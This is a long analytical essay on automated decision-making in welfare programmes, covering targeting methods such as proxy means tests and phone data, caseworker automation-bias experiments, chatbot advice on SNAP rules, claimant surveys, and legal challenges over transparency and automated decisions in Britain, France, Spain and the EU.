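On 13 November the federal government let states delay cutting anyone off Medicaid until July 2027. States have until 11 December to decide whether to delay (Galewitz 2026, *It’s the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*). ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026) reports that by late November about a dozen had said they would use the extra time and Iowa had said it would not. States that delay must still check whether people comply with the work requirements, so they have six months to check the system's decisions for errors before anyone loses insurance because of one, which neither Indiana nor Arkansas did.

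The same law widened SNAP's work rule. SNAP participation fell by 14% between June 2025 and August 2026, faster than forecasters expected. It fell by about half in Arizona, where officials blamed the state's struggle to implement the new rules. These totals have no comparison group, so they cannot separate the effect of the rule from the effect of how it was administered.

### How a proxy means test misses poor households

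American states can look up most people's wages. Where much of the population works informally, agencies often use a proxy means test instead. Its weights come from fitting an equation to the survey of household spending:

log(spending per person) = *w*<sub>0</sub> + *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *e*

Each *x* is one of the observable traits. The weights *w* minimize the total squared error across the sample, and *e* is what the traits don't explain.

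In a simpler, invented version in dollars, the formula estimates a family's monthly spending per person. It starts at $80, subtracts $5 for each member of the household, and adds $12 for a concrete floor and $18 for a motorbike. Families with an estimate above $60 get nothing. Siti's family of four has both the floor and the motorbike, so its estimate is $90. Her husband fell ill in the spring and cannot work, and the family now spends $50 a person. It gets nothing because the formula still counts the floor and the motorbike, which the family had before he fell ill.

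The regression's error term, *e*, includes the effects of illness, lost jobs and failed harvests. A regression also predicts averages, so it tends to overestimate the spending of the very poorest. A good formula might explain half of the variation in spending. A programme that uses such a formula and has places for 20% of households would miss 43% of the poorest fifth, assuming that estimated and actual spending both follow bell curves, interviewers record every trait correctly and the survey is up to date.

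*A Poor Means Test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018) tested several versions of the method on survey data from nine African countries. The standard formula was good at excluding households that were not poor, but it also excluded many poor ones. Giving everyone the same amount, or using a simple scorecard based on who lives in the household, reduced poverty as much or nearly as much for the same budget.

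### Formula or neighbours in Indonesia

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) ran an experiment in 640 Indonesian villages, which they report in *Targeting the Poor*. Each village had a fixed number of one-off payments, worth about $3 each, and the researchers randomly assigned it one of three ways to choose the recipients:

- In the formula villages, interviewers recorded 49 traits and a proxy means test chose the poorest households.
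- In the community villages, residents held a meeting and ranked every household from poorest to richest.
- In the hybrid villages, residents drew up a ranking, and the formula then chose among the households near the bottom of it.

The researchers had already measured each household's spending and counted a household as poor if it spent less than $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices. The formula misclassified about 30% of households, and the other two methods about 33%. For a typical programme, that gap is too small to affect poverty much. Exclusion error was high under all three methods. The formula missed roughly half of the poor households, and the meetings did no better.

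Residents were nevertheless much happier with the community method and made far fewer complaints about it. Favouritism by village leaders did not explain its extra errors. Residents seemed to define poverty differently from the researchers. Among households with the same spending, they tended to rank widows as poorer and educated people, who could earn more, as richer. Some of the "errors" are therefore disagreements about who deserves help. The researchers scored both methods on spending, which favoured the formula because it was designed to predict spending.

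A payment of $3 gives village leaders little reason to cheat, so the result might not hold for a large monthly benefit. The rankings also became less accurate as the meetings went on, and a village that had to rank households every year might do it less carefully.

### Phone records in Togo

When the pandemic reached Togo in 2020, the government wanted to send cash to poor people quickly but had no register of household poverty. It first selected people by place and by the occupation on their voter registration. The charity GiveDirectly then paid to extend the program to the 100 poorest districts, where a model was used to select recipients based on their mobile phone records.

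Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. They surveyed several thousand phone users about their circumstances and trained the model to recognise how poorer people used their phones. The model then scored every subscriber in the chosen districts.

The model reduced exclusion errors by 4% to 21% compared with the geographic methods the government had considered. These are relative reductions, so if choosing by district missed 60 of every 100 poor people, the model would miss 47 to 58. Togo had no full register of households, but the researchers estimated that the model's exclusion errors would be 9% to 35% higher than those of methods that need one, such as a proxy means test.

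Phone data was therefore better than the options Togo had, but worse than the national survey data it lacked. In an emergency, the comparison with existing options matters more, because a national survey takes years. The comparison with survey data matters more for a permanent benefit, where the government, if it used phone data, would be choosing to miss more poor people in exchange for lower costs and faster payment.

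The test favours some methods over others. Researchers cannot measure a household's full spending in a short telephone call, so for the rural programme they used a proxy means test to classify people as poor. The model was therefore judged by how well it agreed with another estimate. The model also could not score anyone without a phone, and people who share a SIM card with relatives may have received a score that described someone else.

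### Better prediction or more places

Much of this research tries to improve the ranking of applicants. An agency could instead spend the money on helping more of them. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two with what they call the prediction-access ratio:

ratio = marginal value of expanding access / marginal value of better prediction.

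"Value" here means how many of the worst-off people the programme finds. If the ratio is above 1, the programme would find more of them with a small increase in places than with an equally small improvement in the model.

Suppose a town has 1,000 households, wants to find the poorest 200, and has 200 places. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, the result depends on how much of the variation in spending the model explains:

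| Variation explained | Poorest households found |
|---|---|
| 0% (a lottery) | 40 |
| 10% | 68 |
| 50% | 114 |
| 60% | 125 |
| 90% | 164 |
| 100% | 200 |

The number of households found rises by 28 with the first ten percentage points and by 36 with the last ten, but by only 11 between 50% and 60%. A government that knows almost nothing about its applicants, as in Togo, can gain a lot from a crude model. One that already has a reasonable formula gains much less from refining it, unless it can make it nearly perfect.

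If the model explains 50% of the variation, the town would find between three and four more of the poorest households by adding ten places, and about one more by raising the explained variation by one percentage point. The ratio is therefore roughly 3.5. Adding about 31 places would do as much good as raising the explained variation from 50% to 60%.

Whether the town should buy the places depends on their cost, which the ratio leaves out. If each place is a £50 interview, 31 places cost £1,550, less than almost any improvement to a model. At £5,000 each for a year's income support, they cost £155,000 a year, and a better survey might be cheaper. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of helping anyone outside the poorest 200. Most of the extra places would go to such households, many only slightly better off, so the case for more places is stronger than the ratio implies.

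In a severe shortage, adding places can reach more poor households than improving the model. With only 50 places, the 50% model would assign about 40 to households among the poorest 200. A perfect model could reach only ten more of these households, while doubling the number of places would reach about 30 more.

### Strict ranking when places run out

A shortage of places also affects how fairly a ranking treats different groups. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways of allocating a scarce resource, such as housing for homeless people. Under strict ranking, the agency serves everyone in the most urgent category before it moves to the next. Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed portion of the places. Within a category, everyone has the same chance.

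Take 100 urgent cases and 300 less urgent ones, drawn from two groups of 200 people. Group A has 80 of the urgent cases and group B has 20. The weighted version reserves half the places for each category:

| Places | Strict ranking: A served | Strict ranking: B served | Weighted shares: A served | Weighted shares: B served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 70% | 55% | 65% | 47.5% |
| 100 | 40% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
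| 50 | 20% | 5% | 15% | 10% |

Under strict ranking, members of group A have about 1.3 times the chance of getting a place that members of group B have when there are 250 places, and four times the chance when there are 100 or fewer, even though the scoring is the same. Moon and Guha prove that this proportional gap can become arbitrarily large as places run out. If group B had no urgent cases, it would then get no places. The gap in percentage points is 15 with either 250 or 50 places, so an auditor who reported only that figure would miss the change. Moon and Guha argue that people on the losing side notice the proportional gap, and that efficient ranking can therefore make a service feel more unequal.

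This result comes from a simplified model, with no data from a real agency, and it does not show that weighted shares are better. With 50 places, weighted shares turn away 75 of the 100 urgent cases to serve 25 less urgent ones, whereas strict ranking turns away 50. If the categories measure need well, a large gap between the groups may be what the agency intends. The gap is harder to defend if officials built the categories from biased records, and a smaller budget then makes the bias more damaging.

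Ministers and legislators usually decide how many people a programme can support. South Africa's budget for its relief grant covered fewer than three in five of the people whose incomes the government thought low enough to qualify, so even a perfect ranking would have left out the rest.

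## Experiments with caseworkers and surveys of claimants

DWP, France's CNAF and Sweden's social insurance agency have answered critics of their risk scores by saying that a member of staff makes the decision. This protects claimants only if staff notice when the software is wrong. Staff in Michigan approved thousands of false fraud findings, but it isn't clear whether the software misled them or they would have made the same mistakes without it. An experiment can test this by showing similar files to some people with the system's advice and to others without it.

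### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output when it is wrong, even if other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice because it came from a machine. Selective adherence means following the output when it fits a stereotype and questioning it when it does not.

Selective adherence can lead to unfair decisions even when the model is fair. Suppose a model flags 100 honest migrants and 100 honest native-born claimants. A reviewer clears 70 of the native-born claimants but only 50 of the migrants, because she finds the accusations against migrants easier to believe. As a result, 50 migrants and 30 native-born claimants lose their benefit.

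Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both problems in three Dutch experiments, reported in "Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making" (2023). Participants chose which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They saw a prediction of the teachers' performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that human experts had.

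| Participants | Followed an algorithm more than human experts? | Followed advice more when it fitted an ethnic stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | No | Not tested |
| 904 members of the public | No | Yes |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or from experts. The civil servants did not show the same pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. They may also have been more careful because they knew they were in a study.

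People in the experiments showed no automation bias, in that they did not defer more to a machine's advice than to an expert's. Because the experiments compared only these two sources of advice, people could still have deferred too much to both.

Other research suggests that whether a study finds automation bias depends on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. When automation bias did appear among experts doing such tasks, it was much weaker.

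The International AI Safety Report (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work. In a benefits office, a caseworker may be able to accept an automated flag with one click but may have to write a justification to reject it.

### Green's objection, and evidence from child protection

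Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors or correct its biases. He argues that policies that assume they can are harmful because they give agencies a reason to adopt systems that nobody would trust to run alone. When such a system fails, the agency and its supplier can point to the caseworker who was supposed to stop it. Green proposes requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt a system.

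The argument about blame holds even if reviewers are fairly good at catching errors. If a model proposes 1,000 wrongful refusals and staff catch half, 500 people lose money, and the agency can still say a person approved every decision.

Green's claim about what people can do is more open to challenge. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied an American child protection hotline where a fault had made the software display some wrong risk scores. They report that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. Staff could see other information about the family, so they had some way to notice when a score did not fit.

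Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, also measured what happened to the children. In a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, child protection teams in one American county could see a risk score for some reported families but not others. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. Teams of about five people discussed each report and decided whether to send an investigator. They did not have to look at the score, but they did in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

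Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score summarised the family's history, which left the teams more time to discuss what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

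Hospital records are a strong measure because they do not depend on the decisions of the staff involved, unlike the refusals DWP uses to judge its model. But the trial tested whether people could make good use of a working model, not whether they would notice a broken one. The teams also had support that many benefits staff lack, including colleagues to argue with and a supervisor in the room. A team looking for children in danger also has different incentives from an official under pressure to reduce overpayments.

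### When staff overrule the software

Agencies could show that human review is real by publishing how often staff disagree with the system, but few do. Poland's job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the category but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

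Such a low rate could mean that staff are rubber-stamping or that the program is nearly always right. It is hard to interpret without knowing how many errors there were to catch. An agency could test whether its staff catch errors by slipping invented files with known mistakes into the queue and counting how many are corrected.

A high rate of disagreement with an algorithm isn't necessarily good either. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) studied caseworkers at Sweden's public employment service. An algorithm estimates how likely each jobseeker is to find work and recommends either a support programme or an independent job search. Caseworkers can depart from a programme recommendation but must record why. Jobseekers book a time without knowing whom they will meet, so each caseworker gets a roughly random mix of people. This let Rambjer estimate what would have happened if every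 caseworker had followed the algorithm.

An agency that wants to help those most at risk of long unemployment should leave people who will find work anyway to search alone. The employment rate among people left to search alone was 1.3 percentage points lower under the caseworkers' choices than it would have been under the algorithm's. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm on this measure. Caseworkers who departed from the algorithm more often also had lower employment among their jobseekers overall.

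Caseworkers had some ability to predict who would find work. People they sent to search alone because of good prospects found work more often than a random selection would have. Rambjer therefore suspects that caseworkers were partly pursuing other aims. One of their changes was to give more programme places to people born in Sweden, whom the algorithm had recommended less often than their prospects justified. This reduced the algorithm's bias, but employment among those people fell.

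The Swedish caseworkers were assigning support, such as courses, and a mistake there is less serious than a false accusation of fraud. Still, the study casts doubt on the assumption that a person with the power to overrule a system will improve its decisions.

How much attention staff give a score may also depend on its value. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and focused on very high and very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on the family's past. That may be a sound criticism or a convenient way to dismiss the algorithm. A benefits agency that sends staff only its highest-scoring claims would be showing them the kind of score they are least likely to ignore.

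### Why DWP hides the score

DWP tries to avoid automation bias by hiding the model's score from the caseworkers who review requests for Universal Credit advances, so they have to judge each request on its documents. Officials in the Dutch childcare affair were in a worse position, because they knew that the model had rated an application as risky but not why.

The low-scoring requests that DWP mixes in at random are essential to the design. If every file in the queue came from the model, a caseworker would know that each one had a high score. How well the mixing works depends on the proportions. Suppose 30% of the model's requests are fraudulent and 5% of the random ones are:

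| Share of the queue chosen by the model | Chance that any given request is fraudulent |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
| 90% | 27.5% |
| 50% | 17.5% |

When only a few cases are random, a caseworker who treats every request as suspicious behaves almost as if she had seen a high score. A larger share of random cases would make her less suspicious but also delay payments to more people whom the model rated low-risk.

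Hiding the score cannot stop a caseworker's own prejudices from affecting her decision. It also cannot prevent the delay, because the request has already been waiting by the time she opens it.

Withholding the reason for a flag also has a drawback. The child protection teams seem to have benefited from seeing the score because they knew roughly what went into it and could concentrate on everything else. A DWP caseworker doesn't have that knowledge. If the model flagged a request because of an unusual address, she may never check the address, or never realise that it has an innocent explanation. As a compromise, DWP could have her record a provisional decision, then show her the reason and let her revise it. Comparing the two decisions would show whether the reason corrected mistakes or introduced them.

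### Language models that advise caseworkers

A language model's advice is harder to hide from the caseworker, because she has usually asked for it. She might use a chatbot to look up a rule, summarise a long file or draft a letter. Digital Government Hub's researchers found that general-purpose chatbots gave mixed results on SNAP and Medicaid questions and often gave wrong answers in a confident tone.

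The best experiment so far measured how right and wrong answers affect the people who read them. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. They help people apply for SNAP and other programmes but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Experts who had audited SNAP cases checked the answers.

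A control group of 31 caseworkers saw no suggestions. The other 94 saw a suggestion with every question, and the researchers varied the share that were correct from 53% for some caseworkers to 100% for others. Because the researchers set the accuracy, the results do not depend on how good chatbots were in 2025.

Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% of the questions right. Those with the worst chatbots (53% to 73% accurate) scored 57%, and those with the best (96% to 100%) scored 76%. To isolate the effect of a wrong suggestion, Gosciak and colleagues looked at 35 questions on which some caseworkers had received one:

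| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |
| Easy (4 questions) | 75% | 85% | About 25% |
| Hard (20 questions) | 22% | 68% | 13% |

These figures give a rough idea of how accurate a chatbot must be to avoid making caseworkers less accurate. If a correct suggestion raises their accuracy by *g* points and a wrong one lowers it by *l* points, the gains and losses cancel out when a fraction *l* / (*l* + *g*) of the suggestions are correct. That is about 17% for the hard questions but just over 80% for the easy ones. A mediocre chatbot can therefore help caseworkers with obscure rules while making them worse at questions they already answer well. The figure for easy questions is imprecise because there were only four of them, but the difference is very large.

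The caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. Their opinion of a chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04), and they did not follow the better chatbots noticeably more often. They accepted wrong answers. They also rejected right ones, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%.

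As models improve, caseworkers may reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. They could then be the main source of error on legal questions with known answers. Real casework also involves finding out the facts, and even a chatbot that applies every SNAP rule correctly needs someone to ask, for example, whether the client and her cousin eat dinner together.

The experiment was an easy test in some ways, because nobody had to write a prompt and experts had helped select the suggestions. A real chatbot built by Nava, the company that helped recruit the caseworkers, got 85% of the questions right in multiple-choice form but 76% of a subset right when it had to answer in its own words. About 37% of the participants failed an attention check, though overworked caseworkers may not read every screen carefully at work either. Caseworkers took about as long per question with the suggestions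 (37 seconds) as without them (38 seconds).

Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, estimate that Nava's chatbot improves accuracy by 40% in relative terms, roughly equivalent to going from 49% to 69%. They also ran a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use fell over time, and the pilot was too small to establish whether the chatbot made caseworkers' work less burdensome.

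Showing the text of the relevant rule beside a chatbot's answer might help caseworkers judge the answer. Nava's chatbot already links to its sources, and Gosciak and colleagues are testing whether citations improve accuracy. Caseworkers would need time to read the citations. General warnings about chatbot mistakes look less promising because they may also discourage people from relying on correct answers.

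A caseworker who reads a summary instead of the file cannot know what the summary left out. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a Canadian child welfare agency that wanted to know why some cases stayed open so long. They used Llama 3.1, a language model that can run on an agency's own computers, to find case notes that showed a family's progress towards its goals. The tools could follow broad themes through a case but failed where recognising progress required a social worker's judgement, which was where staff most wanted help. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better.

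The evidence on language models in benefits offices is thin. The caseworkers in Los Angeles answered invented questions, and the Canadian study compared a model's labels with people's without testing whether the model changed anyone's decisions. There is no trial in which officials decide real claims with a model's draft in front of them and independent experts then check both the accepted and the rejected drafts.

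### How claimants weigh speed against mistakes

Whether software should make these decisions depends partly on what people will give up for a faster answer. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about this trade-off in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*. In two of their three studies, participants compared a public servant with an AI program that was faster but wrongly rejected more claims. They scored each comparison from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

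| | United States, February 2022 | Britain, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| Share claiming benefits | 20% | 48% |
| Usual wait for a decision | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Extra wrongful rejections that cancel out a week saved | 2.4% | 5% |
| How much lower claimants scored the AI | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| How much non-claimants overestimated claimants' scores | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |

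The British study covered Universal Credit. Its 5% figure means that a program would get about the same score as one that was a week faster but made 5% more wrongful rejections. It does not mean that people approved of either. When the AI was as fast and accurate as a public servant, the average score was 45, slightly in favour of the public servant.

Participants could also have understood "5% more" in two ways. If officials wrongly reject 30 in every 100 claims, 5% more could mean 35 or 31.5. Dong and colleagues treat it as percentage points, which gives 35. In their third study, of 800 Americans in December 2024, they used the other meaning and spelled out the numbers. Participants accepted about 0.2% more wrongful rejections for each 1% cut in the waiting time. With the study's 40-day wait and 30% error rate, they would therefore accept a rise in the error rate to less than 31% in return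 for a five-day saving. A government could be badly mistaken if it took the British result to mean that people would accept five more wrongful rejections in every 100 claims.

#### Who misjudges whom

Researchers also asked some participants to answer as the other group would, and in Britain they paid a small bonus for guesses close to that group's average. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' support for the AI. In both countries, their error was about as large as the real gap between the groups, as if they had mostly assumed that claimants shared their views. Knowing a claimant or having claimed other benefits in the past made no clear difference.

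British claimants guessed non-claimants' scores almost exactly, missing by 0.9 points on average, while American claimants missed by 4.8 points. In the third study, claimants judged correctly how much non-claimants cared about speed but underestimated how much they cared about accuracy, an error about as large as any that non-claimants made. The evidence that non-claimants misjudge claimants is fairly consistent, but the evidence that claimants judge non-claimants accurately comes mainly from Britain.

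The gap between claimants and non-claimants is small, about six points on a 100-point scale, and many claimants liked the AI more than many non-claimants did. It still matters because claimants are a minority, so a national average mostly reflects the views of non-claimants. If claimants are 20% of the population and score a program at 44 while everyone else scores it at 50, the average is 48.8.

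Claimants' reluctance does not seem to come from a greater fear of mistakes. In the third study, they gave errors slightly less weight than non-claimants did, and speed only about half as much weight. The low weight on speed is surprising, since claimants are the ones waiting for the money. They may doubt that a faster system would pay them sooner, or may want something the survey did not offer, such as a person who will listen to their explanation.

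Ten SNAP applicants interviewed for *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) were more positive about language models that would help them apply. They wanted to ask which document to send and how the rules applied to their situation. Some had received conflicting interpretations from different caseworkers and hoped a language model would make the answers consistent. Ten people cannot represent all applicants, but the interviews suggest that an applicant may welcome software that explains a rule and still not want it to decide her claim.

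#### Trust and appeals

In Britain, Dong and colleagues also asked people how replacing public servants with each program would affect their trust in the government. The programs people liked least reduced their trust the most, and extra errors were more closely linked to lost trust than slower decisions were. These answers are predictions about an imaginary policy, and trust after a real scandal may depend more on news reports about the people it harmed.

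Agencies often offer a right of appeal as reassurance. Dong and colleagues told half of their British participants that a claimant could appeal to a public servant. Those participants believed this, but their scores for the AI did not differ significantly from the other half's. They may have expected an appeal to be slow or difficult.

Survey answers are a poor guide to what people do after a real refusal. Most of the people in Michigan whose unappealed fraud penalties the agency reviewed turned out to have had grounds for an appeal. Someone may not appeal because she accepts the decision, never saw the letter, or doesn't know what the computer got wrong.

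A survey also cannot settle how many wrongful refusals are acceptable. The people who wait a week less are usually not the people who wrongly lose their benefit, and a claimant legally entitled to support keeps that right even if most respondents would accept the risk.

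## Who may set, inspect and stop an automated system

A claimant can enforce a legal right against a faulty system only if somebody has the power to correct that system. Legislatures and agencies usually write its rules. Claimants, regulators and courts must be able to see those rules before they can challenge a decision properly or order an agency to stop using the system.

### Setting the rules

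Courts sometimes require the legislature to make the rules itself. Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into categories under a ministerial regulation. In 2018 the country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that Parliament, not a minister, had to set the basis for this profiling in a statute. The profiling ended in December 2019.

A legislature can also legalise a method after officials have used it unlawfully. Until December 2020, Australian benefits depended on when a person earned her wages, but a payslip often covered parts of two benefit fortnights, so officials divided the pay evenly across the days the payslip covered. This was less crude than Robodebt, which spread a total over as much as a year, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded in 2023 that it too had been unlawful. In November 2025 Parliament made the method valid retrospectively and offered affected people payments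 of up to A$600.

American federal law limits who may decide a claim. For SNAP, public employees hired under merit rules must interview and certify applicants. A state may delegate Medicaid eligibility decisions only to another government body with similar employment rules. Indiana therefore had its own officials make the final decisions, while IBM's staff did most of the preparation. But these limits apply to people and do not stop a supplier's software from producing the decision. In Tennessee, a program written by Deloitte ended DiJuana Davis's Medicaid, which a Deloitte employee could not lawfully have done.

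Contracts determine much of what an agency can do with a system it has bought. In 2020 the City of Amsterdam published standard terms for buying algorithms. They require the supplier to give the city what it needs to explain a decision to a resident, and to let auditors inspect the system, though the auditors may have to keep what they see confidential. An agency has to insist on such terms before it signs, because it has little bargaining power afterwards.

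A contract can also determine who receives compensation. Indiana sued IBM over its failed call centres, and in 2017 a judge ordered the company to pay the state $78 million. The families who had lost benefits were not parties to the contract and got none of that money.

Suppliers and agencies often call a formula a trade secret, as Idaho did. The EU's Court of Justice limited this defence in a 2025 case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that people subject to an automated decision can demand an intelligible explanation of how the company used their data. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much they may see. This right depends on whether the score legally counts as an automated decision, which is also the main dispute about France's risk score.

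### Seeing the rules

The Netherlands has a national register where public bodies describe the algorithms they use, and some cities have their own. The city register that de Troya and colleagues studied listed 18 systems in use and two retired ones. Its entry for Avola, the welfare rule engine, gives the data sources, the laws it applies and the complaints procedure. But workshop participants identified hazards that they could not have found from the entry alone, including claimants' inability to contest a wrong decision.

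Rotterdam's Court of Auditors concluded that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform. An entry may be too technical for a claimant but contain too little for an expert to test. Entries may be most useful to a municipal ombudsman, because a city must cooperate with the ombudsman's investigations. Writing entries also makes officials review their own systems.

#### Britain's record and the watchdog's visit

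DWP withholds 17 fields from its public record of the Universal Credit advances model, under a freedom of information exemption for law enforcement. They include the model's name, version and architecture, and how DWP collected and cleaned the training data. Secrecy about the inputs may stop fraudsters from tailoring their requests. DWP also withholds the number of requests the model scores, and it is harder to see how fraudsters could exploit that.

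The record also states that "there is no automated decision making", although software approves many requests, and approving a payment is also a decision.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) protects the rights of European citizens who were living in Britain when it left the EU. Its decision *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), published on 6 August, describes discussions and a site visit at which DWP shared classified information. The IMA could not publish the details, but it was satisfied that the model does not use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor and that these citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage. It took no further action.

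Its first conclusion does not establish the second, because other characteristics can stand in for nationality, and DWP's own assessment found that the model referred non-UK nationals far more often than UK nationals. The IMA discussed that assessment with DWP. It may have seen separate figures for EU citizens, or judged that a short delay was not a disadvantage, but it did not explain this in its published decision. A confidential inspection is better than none, but the public must still trust the inspector as well as the agency.

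#### Code that a court ordered Spain to release

BOSCO is a Spanish government program that determines whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, found that the program turned away some people who were entitled to the discount, and asked for the source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts upheld the refusal.

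In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio access to software that determines social rights, about seven years after Civio requested it. The court held that copyright and possible security risks did not outweigh the public's interest in checking such software.

BOSCO is a rule engine, so its code should contain only conditions that the law already makes public. Reading the code would not help a household cheat unless the code contains a mistake. Agencies have a stronger argument for keeping fraud models secret, because a fraudster who knew the inputs might be able to change them.

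#### What CNAF's code reveals

CNAF, the French family benefits fund, published the code of its risk model. Its *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) lists 17 inputs before France introduced prefilled income declarations and 11 since. CNAF left out nationality, gender, address, previous checks, and behaviour such as how often someone logs in.

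Outsiders can also use the list to see which inputs to question. One input is whether a guardian manages the claimant's file, which probably singles out some disabled people. Another is whether the claimant has corrected a prefilled income figure downwards. According to CNAF (2026), claimants accept 96% of prefilled declarations unchanged. If such corrections raise the score, a claimant who fixes an employer's mistake, as CNAF asks, could become more likely to face a check.

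CNAF also set up an ethics committee, which first met in March 2025. Its members include CNAF staff, claimants' representatives, and experts in law and technology. The committee helps CNAF identify risks and ways to reduce them, but its stated role does not include blocking a model. According to CNAF's minutes from October 2025, it told the committee that the new model had found large overpayments more accurately than the old one in tests from April to July (CNAF, 2025).

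CNAF had shared with the committee an internal study of which groups received the highest scores, and the study became important evidence for CNAF's opponents. Some of the organisations on the committee were also suing CNAF, and the claimants submitted the study to the court. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a brief from early 2026, reports that CNAF objected to this. In the same brief, La Quadrature du Net complains that CNAF was still defending the secrecy of its code in court five days after publishing the new version online. The claimants had not yet received the code of the 2018 version, which CNAF was using when they sued.

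### Contesting a decision

An appeal protects a claimant much better if her payments continue while she waits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that an agency must offer a welfare recipient a hearing before it ends her benefit. Medicaid recipients can usually keep their coverage during an appeal if they ask in time. In Britain, an appeal does not generally restart Universal Credit, so a claimant like Ruth may have to live without the money until she wins.

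DWP states in its record that claimants can appeal decisions on advances "as standard". This appears to be wrong for refusals. In law an advance is a payment on account, and British regulations rule out appeals to the tribunal against most decisions about such payments. A claimant can make a new request or ask DWP to reconsider, but an independent judge would not normally hear her case.

#### When a score counts as a decision

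Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires it, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Agencies often argue that Article 22 does not apply to their models because a human makes the decision.

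The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this defence in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whose bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could have avoided Article 22 because it had not itself refused the loan, and the bank could have avoided it because its staff had dealt with the application.

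Fifteen organisations want France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to apply this reasoning to CNAF, whose software lists the highest-scoring files in order of score for staff to check. The claimants argue that calculating the score is the decision, and that this happens before anyone opens a check. CNAF replies that only an administrative decision counts, that the score does not significantly affect anyone, and that inspectors do not see it. The last point is hard to reconcile with CNAF's statement, in a press pack from the same month, that inspectors rely on the scores along with other information.

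The claimants also argue that if the score strongly influences who faces a check, Article 22 of the GDPR applies. If it has little influence, they argue, CNAF has no good reason to process the data of 32 million people to produce it, because the GDPR lets an agency process personal data only as far as necessary.

This is a good argument about the score's influence, but it does not establish how serious a check is. SCHUFA's score could lead a lender to refuse someone a loan, while a high CNAF score leads to an examination that may change nothing. The Conseil d'État could treat that as a lesser effect, although an inspector's check can be intrusive. Even if the claimants won on this point, France could probably continue the scoring by passing a law with suitable safeguards.

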